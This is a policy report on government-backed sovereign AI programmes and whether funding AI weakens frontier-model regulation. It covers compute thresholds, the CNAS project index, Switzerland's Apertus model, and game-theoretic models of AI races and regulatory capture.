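# Sovereign AI programmes and the regulation of frontier AI

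## Sovereign AI, frontier rules and the two claims to be tested

A sovereign AI programme is a government-backed effort to build or control AI computing, models or data at home, for stated national reasons. Governments in more than sixty countries pay for these programmes, and many are also writing rules for the most capable AI models, which could help people make biological weapons or mount cyberattacks, or could escape their developers' control. A government body that promotes or funds AI and also regulates it has a dual role, and people disagree about whether promoting or funding AI makes it a worse regulator. A state that has funded developers has a reason to regulate them leniently, and companies often warn that strict rules will drive them abroad. But a state with its own computers and engineers may be better at testing models and harder for a developer to mislead.

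### Frontier models and what goes into them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) points out that there is no agreed definition beyond that. The wording companies accepted at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit covers highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so the threshold rises whenever a better model appears.

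Most frontier models come from the United States and China. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers places that host no frontier developer but matter as markets or rule-makers. France and Canada are borderline cases because Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada train and release general-purpose models, but by outside estimates neither company has used enough computing power to count as a frontier developer.

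A model sits in the middle of a long production chain, and chips come near the start. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) notes that US firms design most advanced chips and that factories in Taiwan and South Korea make them. Data centres house the chips and supply them with electricity. A developer uses this computing power to train a model on data, and other firms build applications on the model. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) adds minerals, energy and networks to the chain, along with the skilled people and governance needed throughout, and concludes that almost no country could control all of it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the US share of the world's AI computing at 75% and China's at 15%, which leaves 10% for all other countries.

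### What governments mean by sovereign AI

Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026) distinguishes a "harder" meaning of AI sovereignty, in which every component of a country's AI is domestic, from a "softer" one, in which the government keeps some control and regulatory leverage over technology it gets from others. Most countries cannot achieve the harder version. The softer version is more practical but may give a false sense of security, since the supplier still has the stronger bargaining position. Companies also use the term, usually for something narrower, such as running AI on their own premises.

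Singh and Sengupta treat sovereignty as a matter of degree and write it as a weighted sum:

S = w_D·D + w_C·C + w_M·M + w_N·N

D, C, M and N run from 0 to 1 and stand for a country's control over data, computing, models and norms. Norms here means local languages, values and cultural priorities. The weights add up to 1 and reflect the government's priorities. Spending on any of the four raises its score, with diminishing returns. Control over models also gets a bonus proportional to D × C, so a country with plenty of computing but no data of its own gets no bonus. None of the four terms measures how strictly the state regulates developers, so a country could score highly with or without a tough frontier law.

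Other writers count regulation as part of sovereignty. Stanford HAI cites France and Brazil as countries that are building up regulatory oversight in its name. If sovereign AI includes regulation, asking whether it weakens regulation is nearly circular, so it is better to keep to the narrower meaning of computing, models and data. That meaning also fits what governments do. According to an article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, the concept includes protective rules, but governments have emphasised investment and production.

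### Rules for frontier models

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the EU's AI Act all set duties for frontier developers. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, sets out their provisions.

Reporting is the lightest kind of duty. In California, a large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, and a report with each new frontier model. The law lists the topics the framework must cover and largely leaves the commitments to the developer, but a developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. Incident notice means telling the authorities when something has gone wrong. The deadline for most critical incidents is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois.

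The EU's Code of Practice, which explains how developers can comply with the AI Act, calls for model evaluations with adequate staff, time and computing power, and normally for independent evaluators as well. From 2028, Illinois will require a yearly outside audit, but the auditor will check only whether the company followed the required procedures, not whether its models are safe.

Licensing is the strictest kind of rule, under which a developer may not release a model until the government agrees. None of the four laws requires this. Illinois comes closest, because a large developer must have a disclosure statement on file before it operates a frontier model in the state, but the developer does not need the state's approval.

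Legislators mostly decide which models these duties cover by setting a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a model faces extra duties. Computation is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication, and the developer adds up the operations used in training. The threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU and 10²⁶ in California, so a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train is above the EU's threshold but below California's. The European AI Office can also exempt a model above the threshold or include one below it, and most of California's duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

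A numerical training threshold lets a developer know in advance which side of it a model will fall on, but it is less clear how well the number tracks danger. Developers now get much extra capability by letting a finished model compute for longer when it answers, and training thresholds do not count that computation. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations of training in one design and perhaps only 10²⁴ in another that computes more when it answers. Ansari still considers thresholds useful as a first filter. But the example shows that a law can come to cover less of the frontier without anyone deciding to weaken it, and anyone looking for political causes has to allow for that.

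Laws also differ in whom they bind. A market-access rule binds anyone who sells into a territory, wherever the product was built, so a developer can escape it only by giving up that market. The EU's duties are of this type, since they apply to companies whose models are or will be in use in the EU. A rule on the place of development binds only those who train models there, so a developer can escape it by moving. Some statutes mix the two. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), New York's law covers only models that a company develops or operates at least partly in the state, while California's has no such limit.

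### The weakening claim and the relocation claim

The weakening claim is that a state's AI programme makes its rules for frontier models later, narrower or less enforced than they would otherwise be. Ownership is the clearest reason to expect this. The Wire China's *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty?* discusses proposals for a public fund that would own shares in American AI companies, and warns that a government with a stake in a lab "may think twice before intervening aggressively" on safety or anything else. The same worry applies to a government that owns no shares but has a national champion, a domestic company it favours as the country's leading developer.

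The relocation claim is that strict rules on large developers move AI development to other jurisdictions. It concerns what companies do, so it could be true of a country that has never spent anything on AI. In August 2024 OpenAI (2024) used it against SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill on frontier models, writing that the bill would "lead California's world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, called this a "tired argument". Fortune (2024) reported his reply that the bill would bind any company serving Californians, wherever it had its headquarters. That is a good answer to the idea that a company could escape the law by leaving, but it does not address the worry that engineers might leave anyway. Nor does it address the worry of a member of Congress, quoted in OpenAI's letter, that companies might not release their models in California.

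The relocation claim can be used to argue for weaker rules. The argument is that the country needs a strong AI industry and has paid to build one, and that strict rules would waste this investment by driving the industry away. The more a government has spent, the more persuasive it will find this argument. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, describes and rejects a similar belief in American and Chinese politics, that a nation must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. Warnings about relocation are not always about safety rules. Anthropic's warning that developers "may be forced to relocate overseas", which Abiri quotes, was about energy supply.

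Such warnings are also weak evidence of companies' plans. In *AI regulation*, Lancieri (2025) expects companies to act strategically while governments compete through their AI rules, and a company that wants a lighter law has an incentive to talk about leaving. OpenAI (2025) wrote to California again a year after its letter on SB 1047. By then it had announced that it would sign the EU's Code of Practice, and it wanted the state to avoid inconsistency with the code's requirements, which it described as similar to many that California was considering.

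Either claim can be true without the other. A government might weaken its law because it fears that developers will relocate, even if that fear turns out to be groundless. Or developers might leave, and the government might regulate anyway. So evidence that few companies move would not refute the weakening claim, and a weakened bill would not prove that any company was about to leave.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that Europe's credibility as a regulator depends on an ambitious industrial policy alongside its rules. If that is right, a national AI programme could also strengthen regulation.

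### What weakening would look like

Weakening can take several forms, and some are much easier to see than others:

- The country passes no frontier law, or stops at voluntary guidance. Schwab and colleagues record a confirmed absence as a finding in its own right, which guards against studying only the countries that acted.
- The legislature delays the bill or its starting date. A late start is not always a retreat, since laws often give companies time to prepare.
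- The government raises the compute threshold. A move from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ would release every model in between.
- The law gains an exemption, for instance for research or for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's consent.
- The government suspends fines, so that the duty exists but a breach costs nothing for a time. The EU's timetable had a gap of this sort: developers had to comply from August 2025, and the AI Office could enforce only from August 2026.
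- The regulator enforces lightly. This is the hardest form to detect, and it need not be deliberate. Tran (2026), in *Who Can Change Course?*, observes that regulators may have strong legal powers and too few qualified staff to use them.

### The missing comparison case

A researcher can date most of these. The difficulty is with "otherwise", because saying that a programme weakened a law means comparing the law a country has with the one it would have passed without the programme, and nobody can observe the latter.

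If a government opens a national computing centre in March and postpones its AI bill in September, the timing fits several explanations equally well. The centre may have caused the delay. The ministers who wanted the centre may have disliked the bill all along, or a trading partner may have pressured them. A fear of falling behind may have prompted both decisions. The government may even have decided to drop the bill before opening the centre, to attract investors for it.

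Other countries are an imperfect substitute for the missing case. Schwab and colleagues found that only 22% of the relevant provisions in the twenty jurisdictions they studied were in binding law, and that outside the EU none of the twenty had a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models. These places have no frontier developer, so protecting one cannot explain the lack of binding rules. But many of them have industrial policies for AI, and some have smaller developers they would like to see grow, so they are not a clean control group. California is home to several of the largest developers and has a binding law.

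Early drafts are probably the nearest thing to the unobserved law. Abiri reports that China's 2023 rules on generative AI dropped the draft's blanket licensing requirement but kept security assessments and strict content rules. The draft shows that officials considered stricter rules, but not why they changed their minds. Abiri notes that because deliberations in Beijing are closed, scholars have to infer the motive from public messaging and successive versions of the rules. The record of enforcement is even shorter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judged it too early to assess in detail how the new legal requirements affect the way companies handle risk.

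The remaining option is to combine kinds of evidence that have different weaknesses. Project records show what governments pay for and when, though an announcement proves only an intention. Theoretical models can be used to identify the conditions under which a state gains by regulating less or more. Documents on export controls, which require a government licence before goods such as chips go abroad, may show that a foreign government's terms influenced an apparently domestic choice. National case reports sometimes record ministers' stated reasons. Statistical studies cover many countries at once but can adjust only for measured differences between them. Company moves bear directly on the relocation claim, and older industries provide decades of examples, while AI provides only a few years.

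## What national programmes build, from the records of 184 projects

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, keeps a public list of sovereign AI projects called the *Sovereign AI Index* (2026). The list starts in December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, and by June 2026 it had grown to 184 projects in 67 countries and the European Union. The records give an idea of what governments are paying for, and so of what they would lose under a strict frontier law.

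### How a project gets onto the list

To qualify, a project needs a written government commitment, such as a law, a contract or a mention by name in an official strategy. The government must also contribute something, such as money, land, tax credits or time on a public computer. The project's stated aim must be to build domestic AI capacity for security, the economy, or the national language and culture, and it must involve computing, models or data on more than a trivial scale. Where the budget is public, the government's share must be at least $2 million for infrastructure and $250,000 for models or data. CNAS keeps these minimums low so that it doesn't mistake a country's lack of money for a lack of ambition. Where the budget is secret, CNAS judges the scale from the hardware or the size of the model.

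CNAS leaves out laws and governance frameworks that involve no investment in technology. This suits a test of the weakening claim, because counting regulation as part of sovereign AI would make the test circular. The condition about stated aims is less suitable, because two countries could buy the same supercomputer and only the one whose ministers called it a strategic asset would appear in the records.

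CNAS also excludes the United States and China, because it wants to follow what happens outside the two leading countries. Most frontier developers are in those two countries, so the index does not cover the governments with the most obvious reason to protect a frontier developer.

Other lists use different criteria for inclusion. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Sovereign Infrastructure Is Emerging as the Next Competitive Advantage* describes a rival index that lists France's Mistral AI as Western Europe's leading sovereign developer. CNAS would count a private company's project only if a government had backed it.

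### Many projects, few large ones

CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) lists one project for January 2023. It counts 51 new projects in the second half of 2025 and 41 in the first half of 2026, a little below the peak but more than in all of 2024. The list has also spread beyond the rich countries of Europe, East Asia and the Gulf that dominated it in 2023. The ten countries that joined it in early 2026, including Ghana, Nepal and Papua New Guinea, all have low or middle incomes. In the first half of 2026, Asia-Pacific added 16 projects and Europe 13. India has 11 in total, more than any other country.

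Most countries have only a few projects, and 40% have just one. Ten countries account for nearly 40% of all projects.

Infrastructure makes up 59% of the projects, models 32% and data 9%. Infrastructure's share is growing, and it accounted for 80% of new projects in the first half of 2026. Only a few places, such as India, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Taiwan, have working programmes for all three of computing, models and data.

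Investment is more concentrated among countries than projects are. According to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of all disclosed investment, and the ten largest spenders for about 90%. Outside the top ten, a country's disclosed total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars.

These sums combine announced plans, signed contracts, approved budgets and money already spent, because the source documents often don't distinguish between them. Governments that announce large plans will therefore rank high, even if they have spent little. One entry, the Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud, has a budget of $3.54 billion and a little over 4,000 of Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation. That is nearly $900,000 per chip, many times what one costs, so the budget presumably covers a great deal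 besides the computers.

### Computing: the Abu Dhabi campus

A government that pays for infrastructure gets buildings with power, cooling and chips, and usually some say over who uses them. The largest plan in the Gulf is a campus near Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes the original design as a five-gigawatt campus, starting with a one-gigawatt data centre. The industry measures data centres by the electrical power they can draw. G42, which the department calls the UAE's "national AI champion", would lead a consortium with American partners. Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) reports that the campus at full capacity could draw power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand.

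The plan has changed since CNAS last updated its data. In March 2026 Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces, and damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE. A month later its armed forces named the campus as a target. Stan (2026), in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, cites a September Reuters report that the UAE now wants a network of smaller, hardened sites, some perhaps underground. Reuters relied on six unnamed people and could not establish whether anyone had approved the new design, or how it would affect the cost and schedule. In late October EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* still gave 2026 as the date for the first 200 megawatts, 4% of the five gigawatts.

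Most infrastructure projects are far smaller than this. The University of Cape Town, for example, is setting up a shared cluster for African researchers with a grant of about $4.2 million, and expects about 100 users in the first year. The British and Canadian governments are among the funders. In a count of projects, the cluster counts the same as any project in the Gulf.

### Models: Apertus

Governments that want a national model usually fine-tune an existing open-weight model, training it further on local data at a fraction of the cost of a new one. About 40% of the model projects train from scratch instead, and CNAS reports that the number of these projects has roughly doubled every year. One reason is that governments fear losing access to foreign models.

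Switzerland's Apertus is one of the models trained from scratch, and its developers have published the weights, the code and an unusually full account of how they built it. Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025. The larger version has 70 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Apertus* that they began by assembling text in 1,811 languages, about 40% of it not in English. They used only openly available material and removed pages whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, even when others had collected those pages before the opt-out.

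The team then split the text into 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and trained the model on them using up to 4,096 Nvidia chips at a time. The main run took about 6 million GPU hours. Afterwards they trained the model to follow instructions, using examples in 149 languages.

The chips belong to Alps, a national supercomputer that also serves climate research and other sciences, and it was not ready for training a large language model. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) reports that the storage was too slow and that software faults made the early runs erratic. At one point the project's web crawling set off alarms at internet providers, because so many requests from one place looked like an attack. Suppliers helped the Swiss engineers with some of the faults, and the paper's co-authors include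 staff of Nvidia and of Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which built the machine. The project gave the Swiss public a model, and public institutions now have people who know how to train one and whose expertise a regulator could draw on.

Apertus has had modest success as a product. The canton of Ticino uses it to translate confidential documents, and users have downloaded it more than four million times. But Ibrahim (2026), in *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, reports that an engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that works with the model, estimated that it was already about two years behind the best American models at its launch. The developers do not dispute that there is a gap. In July 2026 they released version 1.5, which can also process images and audio. With the release, the supercomputing centre CSCS (2026) published a remark by one of the project's leaders that Apertus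 "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

Apertus is also a small counterexample to the idea that national programmes conflict with regulation. Its developers chose their data to comply with the EU AI Act's data provisions, although Switzerland is not in the EU. Ibrahim reports that this caution about data may account for some of the performance gap.

### Data: the smallest category

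A data project pays for collecting material, clearing the rights to it, cleaning and documenting it, and giving developers access to it. CNAS's example from India is AIKosha, a government platform where developers can find datasets for training and testing models. A developer building a speech system for an Indian language can start from material there instead of recording and labelling everything again. The platform does not train models, so its value depends on whether developers have the computing power to use the data. India's programme therefore also pays for computing and models.

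Only one in five of the governments on CNAS's list has a project with an explicit data component, and the Carnegie Endowment likewise finds that only a few countries are actively investing in national datasets or data-sharing platforms. Dataset projects are also the least likely to conflict with a frontier AI law, since such laws regulate model developers.

### How far national programmes are from the frontier

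Parameter count is the easiest measure of how far these models are from the frontier. About two-thirds of the models trained from scratch have fewer than 70 billion parameters, while Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion, at least forty times as many. This comparison exaggerates the difference in computing, because many large models use only some of their parameters at a time. South Korea's A.X K1, for instance, has 519 billion parameters but uses 33 billion for each token.

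Training computation is a better measure for legal purposes, since compute thresholds refer to it. For a model that uses all its parameters, a common approximation is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For Apertus this gives 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴. The developers' more detailed estimate is 6.74 × 10²⁴, which is about two-thirds of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and one-fifteenth of California's 10²⁶. A model with 30 billion parameters would need about 56 trillion training tokens to reach even the EU's threshold, nearly four times as many as Apertus was trained on. Most of the models trained from scratch are therefore probably well below it.

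Apertus itself is close to the EU's compute threshold. LM Studio's *apertus v1.5* reproduces instructions to the new version that mention up to 19 trillion tokens. If that figure includes the original 15 trillion, training a 70-billion-parameter version would have taken about 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the model would cross the threshold at around 22 trillion tokens. Version 2.0 is due in 2027. A model can therefore be years behind the frontier and still come close to a threshold that legislators meant for frontier models, because the threshold is fixed while the best models improve.

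The machines differ even more than the models. The figures below come from CNAS's entries and the Apertus papers, except those for the American company, which come from Morales (2026), *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*.

| Machine or owner | AI chips |
|---|---|
| Adastra2, France | 112 |
| Helios, Poland | 464 |
| Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud | more than 4,000 |
| Alps, Switzerland | 10,752, of which Apertus used up to 4,096 |
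| SpaceXAI, United States | nearly 1.44 million, expected by the end of 2026 |

The chips differ in type, so the numbers are only a rough guide. But 440 of the chips in Poland's Helios are the same type as those that trained Apertus. Training Apertus took 6 million GPU hours, so those 440 chips would need more than a year and a half to train it, even if they ran nothing else. They would need about 23 years to reach California's threshold.

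The Gulf is the exception. The Apertus team put the power use of each chip module at 560 watts, or about 2.3 megawatts for 4,096 modules. A 90-day training run using all the chips powered by the Abu Dhabi campus's first 200 megawatts could reach roughly 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, three times California's threshold, even if only half of that power reached the chips and they were no more efficient than the Swiss ones. If an American company rented the machines, a sovereign AI programme could therefore host the training of a frontier model without having developed one.

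### Foreign suppliers

More than three-fifths of the projects have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those have at least one American partner. American companies therefore take part in about half of all projects. Nvidia supplies GPUs to 45% of the infrastructure projects. Nvidia's true share is probably higher, because some entries omit the chip supplier.

The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% between April and June 2026. This could mean that governments are becoming more independent, or just that they are disclosing less. CNAS finds it hard to imagine any national computing project outside China doing without American technology in the near term. It points out that governments that build data centres to avoid American cloud companies still need American chips to run them.

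Dependence can also come from who owns suppliers and where they operate. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) divide the AI supply chain into 137 elements and record each country's positions in it. Companies headquartered in Switzerland have nine recorded positions, only one of which involves activity in Switzerland. Vietnamese firms hold one position, while four are located in Vietnam, often under foreign owners. Neither having a company's headquarters nor hosting its activity is enough to give a government control. Liu and Turobov also find that national policies tend to name visible end products, such as language models, and overlook the materials, packaging and networking equipment needed to make them work.

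National models also depend on foreign companies. Of the 25 model projects that name the model they started from, 14 used Meta's Llama. Chinese models were almost absent before 2025 but now appear in projects in six countries. Chavez (2026), who co-authored the index, notes in *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* that these include the UAE, whose K2-Think model builds on Alibaba's Qwen and came out only months after the Abu Dhabi campus was announced. Chavez also warns that the supply of open-weight models may be tightening. Alibaba has signalled a more closed approach, and Meta decided after internal safety reviews that its newer Muse Spark model was not suitable for open release in its current form. Meta's safety decisions can therefore deprive a dozen governments of the next version of the model they build on.

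### What a frontier law would mean for these programmes

Most national models would fall outside the frontier laws in force or about to take effect. The majority are fine-tuned versions of other companies' models, and most of the rest were trained with too little computing power to be covered. A university consortium would also be exempt from most of California's duties because it would not meet the revenue requirement, and the European AI Office would have little reason to make an exception to its threshold for a model that is two years behind the frontier. If one of these governments copied California's law, the law would therefore have little effect on its own programme.

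For most of the 67 countries, this rules out the simplest version of the claim that programmes weaken regulation, in which a government regulates frontier developers lightly because the law would burden its own model. If programmes do weaken rules in these countries, they must usually do so less directly.

Chavez lists Japan, India, Germany and South Korea as countries whose from-scratch projects aim at the frontier, and a government may write its law for the developer it hopes to have in five years. A country that needs Nvidia's chips or OpenAI's cooperation may also hesitate to pass a law that either company, or the American government, dislikes. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and public services. Funds in the region were also reportedly discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion, according to *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi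 partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026). If state funds invest, governments there will own part of a frontier developer that they did not build, and concerns about state ownership of developers will apply to them too.

Even without any of this, a minister who has promised voters a national AI industry may oppose a frontier law because it sounds hostile to that industry, whether or not it covers any local company. CNAS's records don't cover legislation, so they can't show how often this happens.

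The project records suggest that exemptions for open-weight models are a provision to watch. Of the 50 model projects in Chavez's earlier data, 43 had released their weights in some form or announced that they would, and most of those that adapt an existing model need other developers to release weights too. Governments with such projects have a direct interest in these exemptions, even if no threshold ever applies to their own models. Hernández-Cano and colleagues acknowledge that open weights make safety harder, because anyone who downloads a model can train its safeguards away.

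A regulator could also use the same machines to test models, which takes far less computing than training them. At one byte per parameter, a model the size of Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes, which would fit in the memory of about 30 of the chips in Helios. A country with a few hundred chips could therefore run and examine models it could never have built, if it had the weights. The entries for the French, Polish and Spanish machines describe access for researchers or companies, and none mentions a regulator.

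## Theory: when building AI gives a state reasons to regulate less, or more

Most national models fall outside frontier laws, so programmes that weaken regulation must mostly do so indirectly, through ministers' hopes, fears and obligations to others. Economists, lawyers and political scientists have described several ways this could happen, each with a counterpart that leads towards stricter rules. Whether the pressure to loosen or tighten rules prevails can depend on details such as who paid for a data centre.

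### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented and serve only as an illustration. Suppose a government is choosing between strict and lenient rules for frontier developers. Strict rules bring the public a benefit B, mainly from accidents and attacks that don't happen, and cost developers C in compliance. The country's AI industry is worth V, and p is the chance that strict rules make it leave. The government prefers strict rules when

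B > C + p × V

Suppose B = 10, C = 3, p = 0.2 and V = 20. The right-hand side is 3 + 4 = 7, which is less than B, so the government prefers strict rules. If a sovereign AI programme then raises V to 50, without changing how dangerous the models are or how likely firms are to leave, the right-hand side rises to 13. The government now prefers lenient rules, which is the weakening claim in its simplest form.

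But a programme may also give firms reasons to stay in the country, such as power supplies and trained staff that they couldn't easily find elsewhere. If p falls to 0.1, the right-hand side is 8, and the government again chooses strict rules. With these values of B and C, it does so as long as p × V is below 7, so a programme that raises V from 20 to 50 must bring p below 0.14 to leave that choice unchanged.

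Whether building AI gives a state reasons to regulate less or more depends partly on who has paid. If a company leaves a data centre, the loss falls on whoever put in the money, whether that was the company or the state. Christoph (2026), in *What Sovereign AI Budgets Actually Buy*, points out that a country with power, water and land for data centres has something scarce to trade, but that a government offering discounted electricity and a tax holiday gives the value of those resources to the investor.

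The calculation assumes that the industry is a single firm that stays or goes, and that the government is a single person who cares about the whole country. It also assumes that the public keeps the benefit of strict rules after the industry has left. This last assumption is reasonable for a rule on market access, but not for a rule on where AI is developed. If the country loses B whenever the industry leaves, the expected benefit is 8 in the first case and 9 in the last, and strict rules are better by only 1 in each.

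If a government relaxed its rules for developers who plainly could not leave, that would be evidence against this account, because the value of the industry should make no difference when p is near zero.

### Fear of falling behind

A government may also weaken its rules when no company is threatening to leave. It starts a programme because it believes AI will determine how powerful countries are, and it judges the programme by how far it is ahead of or behind a rival's. Ministers then come to see safety requirements as delays that harm national security.

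Abiri calls this belief the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it rests on three mistaken assumptions: that a lead gained by deregulating will last, that safety rules slow developers down substantially, and that a country is safer for having moved faster with fewer safeguards. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so a country would give up lasting protection for a short lead. Clear rules can also speed development by reducing uncertainty, although Abiri acknowledges that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental law. Without oversight, dangerous capabilities such as help with biological weapons spread to adversaries too.

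The point about short leads is weaker than it looks, because a single performance figure can hide a larger gap in the abilities that matter most for security. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a test of the Chinese model Kimi K3 by British and American government evaluators in July 2026. On 41 tasks that involved attacking recent software flaws, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best models with private weights did so on about 20. The evaluators had switched off those models' safeguards to measure their maximum capabilities. A small gap may also frighten a government more than a large one, because if a rival is two months behind, a two-month safety test could erase the country's lead.

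### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a mathematical model of how competition affects caution. In the model, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

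A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

The teams are in a Nash equilibrium when none of them can do better by changing only its own choice. In the simplest case, no team knows any capability, even its own. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than a rival's victory, so it gains ε × s × e/μ on average. The price is an extra risk of disaster in the cases it would have won anyway. Those cases have probability 1/n, so the price is ε/n. The two balance when

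s = μ / (e × n)

If this comes to 1 or more, every team chooses complete safety. With μ = 1, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

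In this model, disaster is more likely when there are more teams, when there is more enmity between them, and when they know something about capabilities rather than nothing. But if teams know only their own capability and μ is high, adding teams reduces the risk of disaster, because only weak teams take chances and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

When every team's capability is public, the winner's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With e = 1, a team that leads by 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.2, and one that leads by 0.6 chooses 0.6. If each team stands for a country, a country with a secure lead can be more careful than one that fears falling behind. A programme that brings a second country level with the leader makes the race more dangerous, while one that merges the efforts of several allies usually makes it safer.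 Most national programmes do neither, because their AI models are too far behind. The race model therefore applies mainly to the United States and China, and to the few other countries whose projects aim at the frontier.

The model also contains no government. Each team chooses its own precautions and nobody can compel it to take more, so the model gives a reason to want a common rule but doesn't predict whether any state would adopt one. Armstrong and colleagues mention other refinements they left out, such as levels of enmity that vary between teams. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) presents a game with regulators as well as users and developers. It acknowledges that real companies may relocate to avoid burdensome rules, but leaves competition between regulators to future work.

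The race model depends most on the assumption that taking precautions slows developers down, which is the second of the beliefs Abiri disputes. The model would no longer be convincing if developers that took more precautions reached each level of capability as early as the others. It would also be less convincing as an account of governments if they tended to tighten their rules when a rival was catching up.

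### The dual role and public expertise

A ministry that both promotes and regulates AI has to divide its staff and attention between the two. It can count the investment it has attracted and the chips it has installed, but not the accidents it has prevented. Drawing on economics and political science, Biber (2009) argues in *Too Many Things to Do* that agencies systematically underperform on goals that are hard to measure and that conflict with more measurable ones. This can happen even if no official is corrupt or indifferent to safety, as long as superiors reward the results they can see.

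Splitting the ministry may not solve the problem. *Clarity or collaboration* (2017), published after the American government reorganised several agencies following the Gulf of Mexico oil spill and the housing crash, uses a formal model to show that competing missions do harm an agency's performance, because staff don't know which goal comes first. But splitting the agency can be worse if the work behind the two missions needs coordination, and coordination matters most in the cases where the confusion does most damage.

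Building and regulating AI probably do share some work of this kind. People who have trained a large model know where its weaknesses are likely to be, and they can tell whether a developer's account of its own tests is plausible. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) describes how the British government set aside £100 million in 2023 for a taskforce to secure "sovereign capabilities" in large AI models. Within months the taskforce turned to safety, and it became the AI Safety Institute, the world's first government body of its kind. Leading developers have allowed the institute to test their models before release.

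In the worked example, a body like this can raise B, because better-informed rules prevent more harm, and lower C, because regulators can drop tests that achieve nothing. If B rises to 12 and C falls to 1, strict rules are the better choice even with V at 50 and p at 0.2, because B is 12 and C + pV is 11.

Expertise doesn't give a government the will to regulate, though. *From Turing to Tomorrow* also recounts that the Labour government elected in 2024 had promised binding rules for the most powerful models but did not commit to a bill in its first parliamentary session. It gives fear of losing American investment as one possible reason. Where the law doesn't require developers to give government testers access to their models, the testers have a reason to stay on good terms with the developers.

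Biber's theory would look doubtful for AI if countries with a separate regulator enforced their rules no more strictly than those with a combined ministry. The case for public expertise would look doubtful if governments with strong testing bodies wrote no better rules than those without.

### National champions and regulatory competition

A government that chooses a national champion ties its own success to the company's. Officials may also depend on the company's engineers for advice about what a law can reasonably require. If the company then asks for an exemption, ministers can easily mistake its interests for the country's. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses the term regulatory capture for cases in which industry influence leads to policy that harms the public interest. It draws on interviews with 17 experts to examine how this could happen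 in American AI policy.

A champion can also have reasons to want strict rules. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a company's investment in compliance becomes a barrier to competitors, who must make the same investment before entering the market. A government can also protect its champion by regulating foreign rivals more strictly. In most countries, a compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would do this without openly discriminating, since only foreign developers train models with that much compute.

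A law passed for this reason could still be useful, because it would cover the most capable models, but it might not last. If a government raised its threshold when the champion's next model was about to cross it, that would be good evidence that the law had been protecting the industry more than the public.

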